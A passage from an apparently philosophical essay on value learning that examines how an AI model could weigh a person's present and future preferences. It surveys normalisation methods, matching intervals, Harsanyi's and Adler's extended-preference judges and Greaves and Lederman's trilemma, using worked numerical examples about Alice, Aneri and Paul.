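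### Normalising by the spread of the scores

Stuart Armstrong ran into the same problem with moral theories. Someone unsure which theory is right may want to add up the values the theories assign to each option. But if she adds the raw numbers, a theory that counts total well-being can dominate one that counts average well-being just because its numbers grow with the population, even if she thinks the total theory is very unlikely. His post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill on ways to prevent this. They score every policy the agent could follow by each utility function, then rescale each function so that some statistic of its scores equals 1.

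The statistic can be the range from the worst policy to the best, the distance from the average policy to the best, or the variance, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. In Alice's case, if we use the distance from average to best, present Alice's average for the three homes is 0.53, and her best home is 0.47 above it. Later Alice's average is 0.57, and her best home is 0.43 above it. Multiplying later Alice's scale by the ratio of the two distances, about 1.08 before rounding, makes them equal.

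All three statistics give a $k$ close to 1 and favour the town. This agreement is fragile, though. Suppose the estate agent's list contains three identical farms instead of one, or three identical flats:

| What the method equalises | $k$ with one of each home | $k$ with three identical farms | $k$ with three identical flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 1 (town) | 1 (town) | 1 (town) |
| Average to best | 1.08 (town) | 2.62 (farm) | 0.42 (flat) |
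| Variance | 0.98 (town) | 1.06 (town) | 0.92 (town) |

Under the average-to-best method, whoever draws up the list can choose Alice's home by duplicating an entry. Armstrong had liked this method best because an agent's job is, in a sense, to move the world from a random policy to the best one. In a later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he still found the intuition good but admitted that "random policy" is not well defined.

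Duplicates affect the variance too, though not enough to change the winner here. Normalising by variance is also sensitive to irrelevant details. Suppose the assistant may have to act in either of two equally likely situations, and later Alice only cares what it does in one of them. If we divide that situation into two equally likely versions that differ only in the colour of the ink on a contract, a policy can act differently in each version, so a random policy is more likely to score near the average. This halves the variance of later Alice's scores. To restore it, we must multiply her scale by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives her about 41% more influence.

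The range method passes every test in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that any of the methods pass, although Armstrong calls it the "dumbest" of them. It also handles Michael's case, because it counts only policies the agent could really follow, which excludes Michael's nightmares unless he could bring them about. This restriction is less reassuring when the agent is a powerful AI system that could bring about many nightmares. Armstrong also found it unclear why the worst policy should matter, and worried that the method invites extortion.

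A commenter on the post objected that range normalisation makes behaviour depend on extremely far-fetched possibilities, and proposed giving an extra dollar the same value on every scale instead. The commenter then noticed that a theory with diminishing returns to money would end up with nothing. As less money is allocated to the theory, each extra dollar is worth more on its scale, so holding that value fixed shrinks the theory's weight and reduces its allocation further. The commenter still thought the approach sane for value learning. If Alice is richer in ten years and a dollar means less to her, the approach would scale up everything else she wants at that time.

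The main argument for equalising variance is fairness. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects the other statistical methods and argues that this one most plausibly gives every person or theory an equal say. That may be a good rule for a vote between moral theories, which don't feel anything. But if present Alice would be content in any of the three homes and later Alice would be miserable in the flat, equalising their variances hides this difference, because it sets each self's influence without measuring how much she cares.

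Armstrong's research agenda for combining a person's many partial preferences into a single utility function also has to normalise those preferences before adding them. It leaves open whether to use a general rule or the trade-offs the person already makes in her thinking. Using her trade-offs makes sense for one self at one time. If Alice wants both quiet and company, the assistant can see how much quiet she gives up for company. There is no such trade-off between present and later Alice, because neither ever chooses on a scale that includes the other's feelings. The agenda mostly avoids this problem by aiming at a person's preferences at one moment or over a short interval. It allows for averaging over a longer period, but the average would also need a common scale.

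### Looking for outcomes that keep their value

A statistical rule sets its anchor points whether or not they mean the same to both selves. Suppose instead that we could find two outcomes, each with the same value to the present self as to the future self, and that neither self is indifferent between the two. We could then align the scales completely, as we can align two unmarked thermometers by putting both in freezing and then in boiling water.

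Jacob Ross suggested something like this for moral theories in 2006. Someone may not know which theory of rights is correct, but all such theories should agree about outcomes in which nobody violates any rights, so those outcomes can serve as anchor points. Pettigrew points out that this works because people constructed the theories and know where they agree. Anchor points are harder to find between two people. Both may think it unimportant whether the tree outside the front door is an ash or an oak, yet still give that outcome different utilities.

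Comparing the preferences of two selves of one person looks more promising than comparing those of two people, since the later self can remember the earlier one. Joining the police would change how Aneri feels about conformity, but presumably not how she feels about ice cream. If she prefers chocolate to vanilla both before and after joining, we could assign both selves the same utility for eating chocolate and the same utility for eating vanilla.

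This goes wrong because the utility of eating chocolate ice cream depends on the rest of the life in which she eats it. Suppose chocolate adds 2 to the utility of either of Aneri's possible lives and vanilla adds 1. While she is undecided, she thinks each job equally likely, so chocolate has an expected utility of (5 + 7)/2 = 6 for her and vanilla has 5. Once she is a police officer, she values that life at 10, so chocolate has a utility of 12 and vanilla 11. If a learner sets the two pairs of numbers equal, it has to subtract 6 from everything on the police officer's scale, which lowers her utility for police work from 10 to 4. The police option then scores $3\alpha + 4(1-\alpha)$, which is below 5 for any weights. The learner therefore advises her against joining, and the only reason is that it equated the ice cream utilities.

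Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't help either. An outcome that specifies everything Aneri cares about will specify her job and how much she decides for herself, and she comes to value both differently. Pettigrew concludes that when a person's values change, she is unlikely to value any fully specified outcome exactly as much as before.

### Why the zero matters as well as the unit

When Aneri says that she feels the same about ice cream, she probably means that swapping vanilla for chocolate would still improve a given life by the same amount. Write $U_0$ for her present utility and $U_1$ for her utility as a police officer, and let $o$ and $o'$ be two lives that differ only in the flavour. Her claim is then

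$$U_0(o) - U_0(o') = U_1(o) - U_1(o')$$

This is a fixed interval that sets the unit of the later scale, which is enough in Alice's case. Suppose a bakery nearby would add 0.05 to any home on present Alice's scale and 0.1 on later Alice's, and that she cares about the bakery as much as ever. Then $0.05 = 0.1k$, so $k$ is 0.5 and the assistant should buy the flat. But the measurement has to be very accurate. If the bakery adds 0.08 on later Alice's scale instead of 0.1, $k$ is 0.625 and the assistant should choose the town. Small, stable pleasures are the most natural anchor points, but a small error in measuring them causes a large error in $k$.

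A fixed interval doesn't determine the zero of the later scale. Alice's assistant can ignore that zero because she will become the same later self whichever home she buys. If we add 0.2 to all of later Alice's utilities, every home gains 0.2, so the best home doesn't change.

If the choice determines which future self there will be, adding a constant to one future self's utilities can change which option wins. Suppose someone's present self gives option $a$ a utility of 0.6 and option $b$ a utility of 0.4. The self she would become through $a$ gives $a$ 0.5, and the self she would become through $b$ gives $b$ 0.6. When present and future utilities are summed, $a$ wins with 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 against 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If 0.2 is added to every utility of the self that $b$ creates, the gaps between that self's utilities stay the same, so that self would still make the same choices, but $b$ now scores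 1.2 and wins.

Pettigrew shows that this can always happen if the person would have different values in the two futures, because nothing links the zeros of the two later scales. He notes that the same holds for groups when a decision affects who the members are or what they value. The missing link also limits the statistical methods. Armstrong could ignore the zero because the theories he was combining stay the same whatever the agent does. A learner that advises Aneri can't ignore it, so even if variance gave it the right unit, it would need another way to set the zero.

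### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's own solution has Aneri measure the change in her values against gaps she already knows. As a police officer, she may be able to judge that her utility for some outcome has changed by exactly as much as the gap between two outcomes on her old scale. If she can do this for two outcomes, $o_2$ and $o_2'$, using $o_1$ and $o_1'$ for comparison, then

$$U_0(o_1) - U_0(o_2) = U_0(o_2) - U_1(o_2)$$
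$$U_0(o_1') - U_0(o_2') = U_0(o_2') - U_1(o_2')$$

The only unknowns are $U_1(o_2)$ and $U_1(o_2')$. Solving for the first gives $U_1(o_2) = 2U_0(o_2) - U_0(o_1)$, and we can solve for the second in the same way. As long as the two values differ, they fix both the zero and the unit.

Suppose that before joining the police, Aneri assigned a utility of 3 to police work and −4 to police work with a chronic back injury. As an officer, she judges that her utility for police work has risen by as much as the injury would have lowered it. Her later utility for police work is then 2 × 3 − (−4) = 10. Before joining, she assigned 5 to conservation work and 9 to conservation work with her dream house. She judges that her utility for conservation work has fallen by as much as the house would have raised it, so her later utility for it is 2 × 5 − 9 = 1.

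The learner can then work out the rest of her later scale. Suppose her answers to gambles as an officer place police work at 0.9 and conservation at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 9 on her old scale, so one unit on the new scale equals 15 on the old one. The learner converts any of her later ratings to the old scale by multiplying by 15 and subtracting 3.5. For example, an outcome she now rates at 0.5 converts to 4.

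The same kind of judgement would determine Alice's $k$. If the flat has fallen for later Alice by its original distance from the farm, it is at 0 on present Alice's scale. If the farm has risen by its original distance from the town, it is at 0.6. Then $k$ is 0.6, and the town beats the flat by 1.02 to 1. If Alice had put the farm's rise at 0.55, the flat would have won.

The assistant can at least check her answers for consistency. With $k$ at 0.6, the town should now be at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, down from 0.6. If later Alice says the town has become more attractive to her, at least one of her judgements or gamble answers is wrong.

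### What the later self has to know

To a large extent, this method presupposes the comparison it is meant to supply. The change $U_1(o_2) - U_0(o_2)$ is the difference between what a later self feels and what an earlier self felt, so an officer who can judge its size has already compared the two. Pettigrew stresses that she only has to compare differences, not introspect the absolute strength of her desires. But her judgement about police work implies that it is now worth as much to her as any outcome she used to put at 10. "Police work now means as much to me as that did then" would be an equally good anchor point, and it isn't obvious that the difference is easier to judge.

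The method reduces how much the person has to compare. The learner can use two such judgements, together with ordinary gambles, to put everything else the person cares about on a common scale.

Whether she can make even two depends on how well she remembers her earlier self. Pettigrew expects her to do better than a stranger would, since he thinks his future self will have more insight into his past selves than he has into the minds of close friends. Strohmaier and Messerli note an objection. On the view of personal identity that Pettigrew adopts, being the same person is a matter of degree, so after a big change, a person may understand her earlier self little better than someone else would. The weighing matters most when the change is big. An officer who has come to value conformity may also honestly underestimate how much she used to care about making her own decisions.

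Philosophers also disagree about whether Aneri would be remembering anything definite. Strohmaier and Messerli report Yoaav Isaacs's 2020 objection to another of Pettigrew's proposals, which is to estimate what parenthood would be worth to someone by averaging the utilities of different parents. Isaacs argued that utilities of the usual kind, whose zero and unit can be chosen freely, can't be averaged across people without extra information, for example that a certain value on one person's scale equals a certain value on another's. Pettigrew can accept this, since he takes strengths of desire to be real. For someone who thinks that utilities just summarise choices, there is no fact about whether police work's value to Aneri has gone up by 7. A value learner can't find that number from Aneri's choices alone either, so it has to ask her.

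The learner also has to ask Aneri at the right time. It must advise her before she joins the police, but she can only say how much more she values police work once she is an officer. She could guess now, but the learner would then have only her present self's opinion about both her present and future preferences.

Serving officers might be a better source. Each can compare her own feelings before and after joining, so the learner doesn't have to compare one officer's feelings with another's. The learner would need officers who started out with values like Aneri's, and would have to assume that the job would change her as it changed them. It could also use changes Aneri has already been through. If she once moved from a village to a city, she can say how her feelings about cities changed. That would give the learner some idea of how consistent her judgements are, but not of how much police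 work would change her.

When the options lead to different selves, the learner can never check all of the judgements it needs. If Simone has a child, she can say how her feelings about parenthood have changed, but there will never be a childless Simone to make the other judgement. Baumann sets aside comparisons between a person's present and later selves as a separate problem. In principle, matching intervals could connect the two problems, because each possible Simone can compare herself with the Simone who is deciding now. But Baumann also allows that Simone may be young and have no preference yet about children, in which case the method has no earlier utility from which to measure the change.

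Sometimes the assistant can put off the comparison. In the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a commenter suggested giving each competing theory a share of the resources now and leaving most of the negotiation for later, when people may understand better how to combine values. Alice could rent the flat for ten years and then judge how much she minds it. She would still have to keep enough money for the farm, and how much is enough depends on $k$. Simone can postpone having a child for a while, but she can't try parenthood partially to find out how she would feel about it.

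## Judging outcomes with the future self's features

The methods described so far start with two separate scales and need something to connect them. John Harsanyi proposed using a single judge instead. If one person compares everyone's situations, all her answers lie on one scale.

This judge ranks pairs, each made up of an outcome and a person with all their features, including tastes. Pettigrew imagines that Aneri has two friends she knows well, Ben and Camille. On Harsanyi's view, Aneri can say whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, just as she can say which of two outcomes she wants for herself. Both writers call these judgements empathetic preferences. They are the same kind of extended preferences that settled the case of the diner and her steak.

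### One judge and one scale

Write $(o, i)$ for the outcome $o$ together with the features of person $i$. The judge answers standard gambles over these pairs, with utility $a$ for the worst pair and $b$ for the best. If $p$ is her indifference point for being $i$ with outcome $o$, then

$$U(o, i) = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

and this number serves as person $i$'s own utility for $o$.

The method's one condition is that when the judge holds a person's features fixed, her answers must agree with that person's own. If Ben prefers one outcome to another, Aneri must prefer being Ben with the first to being Ben with the second, and she must rank gambles over Ben's outcomes as he does. Otherwise the numbers measure what Aneri would want for Ben instead of what he wants.

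To use the method for one person, we replace Ben and Camille with that person's present and later selves. In our example of Alice choosing a home, present Alice is the judge. Suppose she rates living in the flat with her present tastes as the best pair, at 1, and living in the flat with her later tastes as the worst, at 0. She rates living on the farm at 0.3 with her present tastes and at 0.8 with her later ones.

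She doesn't have to judge the town, because the agreement condition determines its value. Present Alice's gambles put the town 60% of the way from the farm to the flat, which gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72. Later Alice's gambles put it 70% of the way from the flat to the farm, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

| | City flat | Small town | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With present Alice's features | 1 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
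| With later Alice's features | 0 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1 | 1.28 | 1.1 |

The town wins. The distance between the flat and the farm is 0.7 for present Alice and 0.8 for later Alice, so $k$ is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If Alice had used her later tastes and put the town at 0.4, halfway between the flat and the farm, the assistant would detect an error, because later Alice wouldn't put it there.

Like matching intervals, this takes only two answers beyond the ordinary gambles. It also fixes the zero as well as the unit, so it would work for Aneri too. And Alice can answer now, whereas matching intervals had to wait for the later self. (Pettigrew doubts that people can imagine a very different future self well enough to do this.)

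The assistant has to ask people which tastes they want to have, because ordinary choices don't reveal this. Voorhoeve describes two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same extent. One would gladly swap his taste for food for a taste for music, and the other wouldn't. A learner that watched them only in restaurants couldn't detect this difference.

### What the judge has to imagine

Suppose the assistant asks Alice whether it is better to live in the flat with her present tastes or on the farm with her later ones. She could interpret this question in at least three ways.

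Alice might imagine herself on the farm in ten years but judge it by her present tastes. She will then choose the flat, and her later tastes will have had no effect on the answer. William Vickrey's version of the impartial judge, from 1945, works the same way. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, describes this judge as someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of receiving any member's income. The judge keeps her own preferences, and Mongin objects that she therefore hasn't stepped outside herself far enough to be impartial.

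Alternatively, Alice might adopt her later tastes and answer as later Alice would, in which case she will say the farm. Harsanyi asked for something like this in a 1955 footnote, where he wrote that we should judge another person's position by that person's attitudes and tastes. But Alice has only predicted how later Alice would rank the homes. If she then judges the flat by her present tastes, she has two verdicts on two scales, which is what the assistant had to begin with.

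Finally, Alice might use her present preferences to rank whole lives, counting the tastes she would have as part of each life. She compares living in the city and loving it with living on a farm and loving that. If she cares only about enjoyment and expects to enjoy the farm more, she will choose the farm. If she thinks a life among theatres and strangers is worth more than a quiet one, she may choose the flat, even though she knows how happy she would be on the farm. Voorhoeve uses "preference type" to mean everything that determines how a person would rank both situations and ways of being. On this reading, Alice ranks preference types along with situations, using the type she has now.

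Only the last reading gives the single ranking that the method needs, and it is also the only one on which the agreement condition can fail. Prasanta Pattanaik argued in 1968 that the condition can't fail, because to experience someone else's situation the judge has to imagine becoming that person, and so must value the situation as that person does. Greaves and Lederman reply that two people can imagine the same thing and still react to it differently.

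Greaves and Lederman think it makes sense to prefer being someone else. A sick person can prefer to be well even if she knows she will stay sick, and someone can likewise prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus while knowing that she is neither. Alice's case is even easier to make sense of, since she will be later Alice.

### The argument that everyone shares the same extended preferences

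The method may give different answers depending on who judges the outcomes. If later Alice did the ranking, she might put the farm with her tastes at the top and judge that the difference between farm and flat matters three times as much to her as to present Alice. Then $k$ would be 3 and the assistant should buy the farm. Mongin makes the same point about societies. Unless everyone has the same extended preferences, Harsanyi's method gives each observer her own utilitarian formula.

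Harsanyi thought that everyone does have the same extended preferences, at bottom. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) starts from the fact that people's preferences have causes, such as their genes, education and experience. Let $R_i$ be a complete list of the characteristics that explain person $i$'s preferences, and let $A$ be her situation. Then psychological laws determine her utility:

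$$U_i(A) = V(A, R_i)$$

Since $R_i$ contains everything that makes people differ, the function $V$ must be the same for everybody. Harsanyi admits that we know little about $V$. He expects us to make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, and he isn't sure he could tell whether the admirers of esoteric abstract art really enjoy it. But he thinks comparisons between people are meaningful even when we get them wrong.

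If this were right, a value learning system could estimate $V$ from data about many people, enter Alice's present and expected characteristics, and get both sets of utilities on one scale.

The argument fails, however, because it confuses two roles that a characteristic can play, as Broome (1993) explains in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Suppose someone's taste for comfort $c$ over excitement $e$ grows with her age $t$. Either of these functions describes her preferences:

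$$F(c, e; t) = \frac{t}{100} \log c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right) \log e$$

$$G(c, e; t) = \log c + \left(\frac{100}{t} - 1\right) \log e$$

$G$ is $F$ multiplied by $100/t$, which is a fixed positive number at any given age, so the two functions always imply the same choices. For example, under both functions, at 40 she prefers 40 units of comfort and 60 of excitement to 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement, and at 60 she has the opposite preference.

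If she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement at both ages, $F$ rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60, while $G$ falls from 9.63 to 6.55. Neither change shows whether she is better or worse off at 60, because age is only a cause of her preferences in these formulas, which contain no information about whether she likes being older. Broome uses the semicolon before $t$ to separate this cause from the things she has preferences about, and warns against reading it as a comma.

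$R_i$ in Harsanyi's formula plays the same role as age. The function $V$ may correctly predict what each Alice would choose, but those choices don't depend on $k$, so a learner can't find $k$ from any amount of data about what people with various characteristics choose.

The mistake could do damage in a system that acts. Broome gives an example about addiction, adapted from the economist Menahem Yaari. The more whisky a person drinks today, the more bread she will give up for whisky tomorrow. If $w_1$ is today's whisky and $w_2$ and $b_2$ are tomorrow's whisky and bread, then both $w_1 w_2 + b_2$ and $w_2 + b_2/w_1$ describe tomorrow's preferences. Suppose she will have 3 units of whisky and 4 of bread tomorrow. If today's whisky goes up from 1 unit to 2, the first function rises from 7 to 10 and the second falls from 7 to 5. A system that maximised the first would give her more whisky today,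 and one that maximised the second would withhold it, although both systems have the same information about her.

Defenders of the causal argument had tried to get around this by including the causes of people's preferences in the descriptions of what they rank. On this view, two people may seem to disagree only because the descriptions omit something. Serge-Christophe Kolm held that if the descriptions include everything that makes people's preferences differ, the preferences that remain are necessarily identical.

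Broome answers with his own case. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's values, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that as an adviser he wouldn't care about knowledge in the same way. But he cares about it now, and a fuller description of the adviser's life, including how the adviser came to have those values, doesn't change that. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. He calls it a "fantasy" to think that we escape the influence of a cause by contemplating it.

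It is reasonable to guess that many people's present and future selves have closer extended preferences than two strangers do, because they share their genes and most of their history. But sharing these doesn't guarantee that their extended preferences will be closer. Whatever turns Alice against city life over the next ten years may also change her opinion of people who love cities.

Broome also finds a second argument mixed in with the causal one. If Alice took on every feature of another person, nothing of her own personality would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for her as it is for the other person. The same is true for anyone else, so if people prefer what would be better for them, everyone must rank such lives the same way. Broome accepts everything except the assumption about what people prefer. He doubts that either he or the financial adviser is irrational or misinformed,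 and he doubts that every pair of lives has an objective ranking.

### Adler's sympathetic judge

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, thinks Harsanyi went wrong even earlier, when he asked the judge to imagine having someone else's features.

Some features are impossible for the judge to have. Adler's example is Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and has to compare a life that Cleopatra might have led with one that Shakespeare might have led. Plausibly, nobody born in the first century BC could have been Sue Dean, so the method requires her to have a preference about something impossible. This problem mostly disappears for two selves of one person, because they have the same birth date. It would arise only if someone's psychological history were essential to who she is and a change of values broke the continuity of that history.

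Adler's other objection is that a judge can prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to how well it goes for the person living it. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment may rank being a wrongdoer in prison above being one who got away, although prison is worse for the prisoner. Likewise, present Alice might rank the farm low because she disapproves of keeping animals. The assistant would then wrongly treat her disapproval as evidence that life on the farm will go badly for later Alice.

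Adler proposes replacing empathy, which puts the judge in another person's position, with sympathy, which means caring about that person. His account has two parts.

- To compare two outcomes for the same person, the judge asks which outcome she would prefer if she cared only about that person.
- To compare one person in one outcome with another person in another, she judges directly whether the first is at least as well off as the second.

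The second part differs because nobody can care only about Maurice and only about Jean at the same time. In Adler's formal framework each person has one set of tastes, so a learner that used it for Alice would have to represent her two selves as two people. The comparison it most needs, between later Alice on the farm and present Alice in the flat, would then depend on a direct judgement of which of them is better off.

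Adler doesn't insist on Harsanyi's agreement condition. The condition would have to exclude preferences that aren't self-interested, and even then he finds it "far from compelling", because someone who cares about you may think you are wrong about what is good for you. A sympathetic judge might think that later Alice undervalues her health, and so rank salad above the burger on her behalf. Adler also offers a version that includes the condition, for people who think an informed person is the final authority on her own interests. The choice matters a great deal for an assistant, because only the version without the condition lets it overrule Alice's preference about dinner for her own good.

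Adler doesn't expect judges to agree with one another either. He suggests pooling their answers, so that one life counts as at least as good as another only if every judge ranks it that way. If two judges rank a pair of lives in opposite ways, neither life counts as better and they don't count as equally good. He concedes that critics may think this leaves too many pairs of lives unranked. He replies that if facts about well-being just are what informed judges converge on, the ranking should have gaps where they don't converge.

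One could object that this account is circular, because it explains well-being by what people think about well-being. Adler compares it to defining an object as red if it looks red to normal observers, which isn't an empty definition because it specifies whose judgement counts. But this kind of definition works better for colour, because normal observers mostly agree about colour.

Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that Adler's and Harsanyi's models only rank people's situations and don't compare strengths of preference between people. This is too harsh, because Adler suggests that judges could also compare gaps in well-being directly, and Harsanyi points out that if each person already has a lottery scale, comparisons of level are enough to align the units. Suppose a judge decides that later Alice is exactly as well off on the farm as present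 Alice is in the town, and exactly as well off in the flat as present Alice is on the farm. These levels are 0.6 and 0 on present Alice's original scale, so later Alice's whole range covers 0.6 of a unit on that scale and $k$ is 0.6. But Gandjour is right that sympathy alone doesn't produce this number. It comes from the two judgements that the levels are equal, which an assistant can't check against anything Alice does.

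### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

Greaves and Lederman consider whether extended preferences could make comparisons between people true. They have in mind a theory on which a person's life goes better to the extent that she gets what she prefers, counting only the self-interested preferences she would have if she were rational and well informed. On this theory, one situation is better for a person than another exactly when she prefers it for herself. It also seems in the spirit of the theory that if everyone would rather live one life than another, the life they prefer is better.

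These two principles can contradict each other. The argument works for any two people, so take the two Alices, one with city tastes and the other with country tastes. Suppose they both admire people whose tastes aren't confined to their surroundings. On a farm, both would rather have city tastes, and in a flat, both would rather have country tastes. Then:

- The flat with city tastes is better than the farm with city tastes, because present Alice prefers it for herself.
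- The farm with city tastes is better than the farm with country tastes, because both Alices prefer it.
- The farm with country tastes is better than the flat with country tastes, because later Alice prefers it for herself.
- The flat with country tastes is better than the flat with city tastes, because both Alices prefer it.

This ranking is circular, so no scale can represent it. Each Alice's own ranking is consistent, though. Present Alice ranks both lives in the flat above both lives on the farm, and later Alice does the opposite. The circle arises because each would overrule the other's tastes about where to live. The agreement condition forbids this, and Greaves and Lederman see no other plausible principle that would prevent such circles in general. The defender of extended preferences therefore needs the condition to hold for rational and informed people, and has three options.

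One option is to keep the ordinary standards, on which a person is rational if her preferences are consistent, and informed if she knows the relevant facts. But then the condition is false. Greaves and Lederman borrow Broome's example of Olga, who values the academic life, and Neil, who values a banker's. Olga may think so little of a banker's preferences that she would want them to be frustrated if she had them. She isn't missing any facts or contradicting herself. Harsanyi defended the condition by appeal to consumer sovereignty, but we can respect someone's right to order meat and still think that in her place, even with her tastes, we would rather have the fish. Comparisons based on extended preferences can then go against what people want for their own lives, which is incompatible with the theory.

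The defender could instead raise the standards for being rational and informed, so that a fully informed person knows which lives are better and a rational one always ranks a life at least as high as another if it is at least as good. The agreement condition then follows, because Olga's own preferences settle what is better for Olga, and every rational and informed person must agree with them. However, nothing yet forces these people to agree about whether Olga's life is better than Neil's. If two of them have opposite preferences about that, neither life can be at least as good as the other, because otherwise one of the two people would be ranking them wrongly. In a population the size of a medium-sized country, somebody will dissent about almost every such pair, so nearly all comparisons between people are lost. For example, a single rational person who thinks education is bad would be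 enough to stop a life with more education from counting as better than an otherwise identical life.

The last option is to raise the standards until rational and informed people can't disagree at all. This preserves the comparisons, but the preferences it relies on are very strange. Under these standards, what Robert would prefer if he were rational depends on what Sarah would prefer, and might have been different if she had never existed, even if he doesn't care about her. His idealised preferences may also have little to do with what he actually values. The explanation is also circular, since a life is better because rational people prefer it, and people count as rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic.

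### When the two people are one person at two times

Greaves and Lederman assume for simplicity that nobody's preferences change. They suggest in a note that we could divide a person into "preference-slices", one for each set of preferences she has during her life, and treat the slices as separate individuals. If extended preferences could support comparisons between people, they would then also support comparisons between slices. The trilemma also applies to slices, though some of it is weaker.

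Far fewer comparisons disappear with two judges instead of millions, because fewer pairs of lives will have a dissenter. Present and later Alice presumably agree, for example, that more education is better than less. But they are most likely to disagree about the pairs the assistant needs, such as country life with country tastes against city life with city tastes. The number of judges can also grow. If Aneri is considering ten careers and each would give her different values, ten possible future selves might dissent, and it is unclear whether a self who will never exist should have a veto.

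It is also easier to accept that one party's ideal preferences depend on the other's when both parties are the same person. It is odd for Robert's to depend on Sarah's, but it would be normal for Alice's considered view of her life to depend on what she will think of it later. The other two problems with forcing agreement remain. A designer who idealised Alice's present and future selves until they agreed would probably have to change what at least one of them fundamentally values, and would need to know which life was better to decide which self to correct.

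The agreement condition fails just as badly for a future self as for a stranger. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, she may well have been in Olga's position. She expected to want burgers and wanted that craving to go unsatisfied. People probably want this for their future selves more often than for strangers, because they care more about how their own lives go.

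An assistant can partly get around this, because it only needs a usable estimate and doesn't have to explain what well-being consists in. It can impose the agreement condition, as in the table above, by taking each Alice's ranking of the homes from her own gambles and asking the judge only for the two answers that link the scales. The result can't contain a circle, because every life gets one number. But the assistant still has to choose a judge, and if the Alices' preferences form a circle, it will have to override something on which they both agree.

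Greaves and Lederman recommend no longer basing comparisons between people on extended preferences, and they sketch two replacements. The first compares people by the structure of their separate rankings, for instance by treating two people as equally well off if each has the option third from the bottom of her list. The zero-one rule and normalising by variance belong to this family and have the weaknesses already described. The second accepts that there are basic facts about how strongly each person wants things, which can be compared across people and don't reduce to rankings. Pettigrew's view that strengths of desire are real mental quantities fits this approach. On that view, what Alice says about life on the farm with her later tastes is evidence of how much she will want to be there, and the assistant can treat it like any other forecast that may be wrong.

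## When present and future selves disagree about who it is better to be

The choice of judge matters most when a person's present and future selves would each rather be who they are, as in Voorhoeve's example of Paul, a struggling artist who may become a banker. Suppose Paul asks an assistant to help him choose between art school and business school. If he goes to art school, he will keep his artist's tastes and go on struggling, whereas if he goes to business school, he will acquire a banker's tastes and succeed in banking.

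### What the artist and the banker want

Paul's limited preferences rank situations with his tastes held fixed. Given his artist's tastes, he would rather be a struggling artist than a successful banker. That would settle the choice if neither job would change him. But business school would change him, so the choice depends on his extended preferences, which rank situations together with the tastes he would have in them. Paul thinks a life devoted to art is better than any other, however successful, so he would rather struggle and love art than succeed in banking and love banking.

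Voorhoeve measures these preferences with a standard gamble. For Paul the artist, the best possibility is to be a successful artist with an artist's tastes, which scores 1. The worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's tastes, which scores 0. He is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. Life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes scores 0.3 on his present preferences, but would score 1 on the preferences he would have if he became that banker.

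One reason for the assistant to care what Paul thinks of tastes he doesn't have yet comes from Voorhoeve, who argues that commitment involves wanting to stay committed. Someone devoted to ending world poverty wants to go on wanting it, and a loving partner tries to keep loving. A person who didn't mind what she came to value, or who wanted only tastes that are easy to satisfy, couldn't be committed to anything in this way.

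He also assumes that Paul is well informed and that nobody has coerced or manipulated him. Paul might change through contact with friends or as time passes. So the assistant can't dismiss the banker's opinion as the product of a bad process.

### A gain or a loss

If the assistant scores each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, becoming a banker raises his score from 0.8 to 1, so the assistant should recommend business school. If it scores both lives by his present preferences, becoming a banker lowers his score from 0.8 to 0.3, so the assistant should recommend art school.

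If the assistant scores each life by the preferences Paul would hold in it, it ignores his present preferences about who he becomes. A studio or a circle of artist friends might help him keep his love of art. The assistant would value these less than whatever would make him a banker, if he could satisfy a banker's tastes more fully than an artist's.

Judging every outcome by Paul's present preferences as an artist ignores the preferences he would have as a banker. Suppose he has already become a banker, and someone offers to restore his old tastes. By the artist's preferences, he should accept. But he now thinks he has the best life available to him, and Voorhoeve finds it inappropriate to judge him by values he no longer holds.

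In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) defends scoring each life by the attitudes the person would have toward it if she led it. He thinks that how she would have felt about a life if she had never led it is irrelevant to how good it is for her. In one of his cases, someone would detest both of two possible lives if she led the first, and would love both if she led the second. If her dislike counts as −20 and her love as 20, averaging the attitudes of her two possible selves gives each life a score of 0, as if it didn't matter which she led, even though she would hate her life if she led the first and love it if she led the second.

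That is a good argument against averaging over selves who might never exist, but it is less persuasive in Paul's case, because Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout a given life. Paul's present self, the artist who objects to business school and is asking for advice, exists whichever school he chooses.

Bykvist also distinguishes attitudes that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't, which could help the assistant tell whether there is a conflict at all. A bachelor may want to be married only if he would still want it once he was married. Similarly, if Paul wants to make art only for as long as he cares about it, he has no objection to becoming a contented banker. Ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. Someone can want to be honest and healthy in the future even if she will have become dishonest and lazy by then.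 Alice's request that her assistant refuse her later orders for fast food seems to express an unconditional preference like this. The assistant should ask Paul whether his preference is conditional, because it can't tell from his ratings of 0.8 and 0.3.

### Averaging over time

A compromise would be to average Paul's two sets of preferences, weighted by how long he holds each. Voorhoeve thinks this has both faults.

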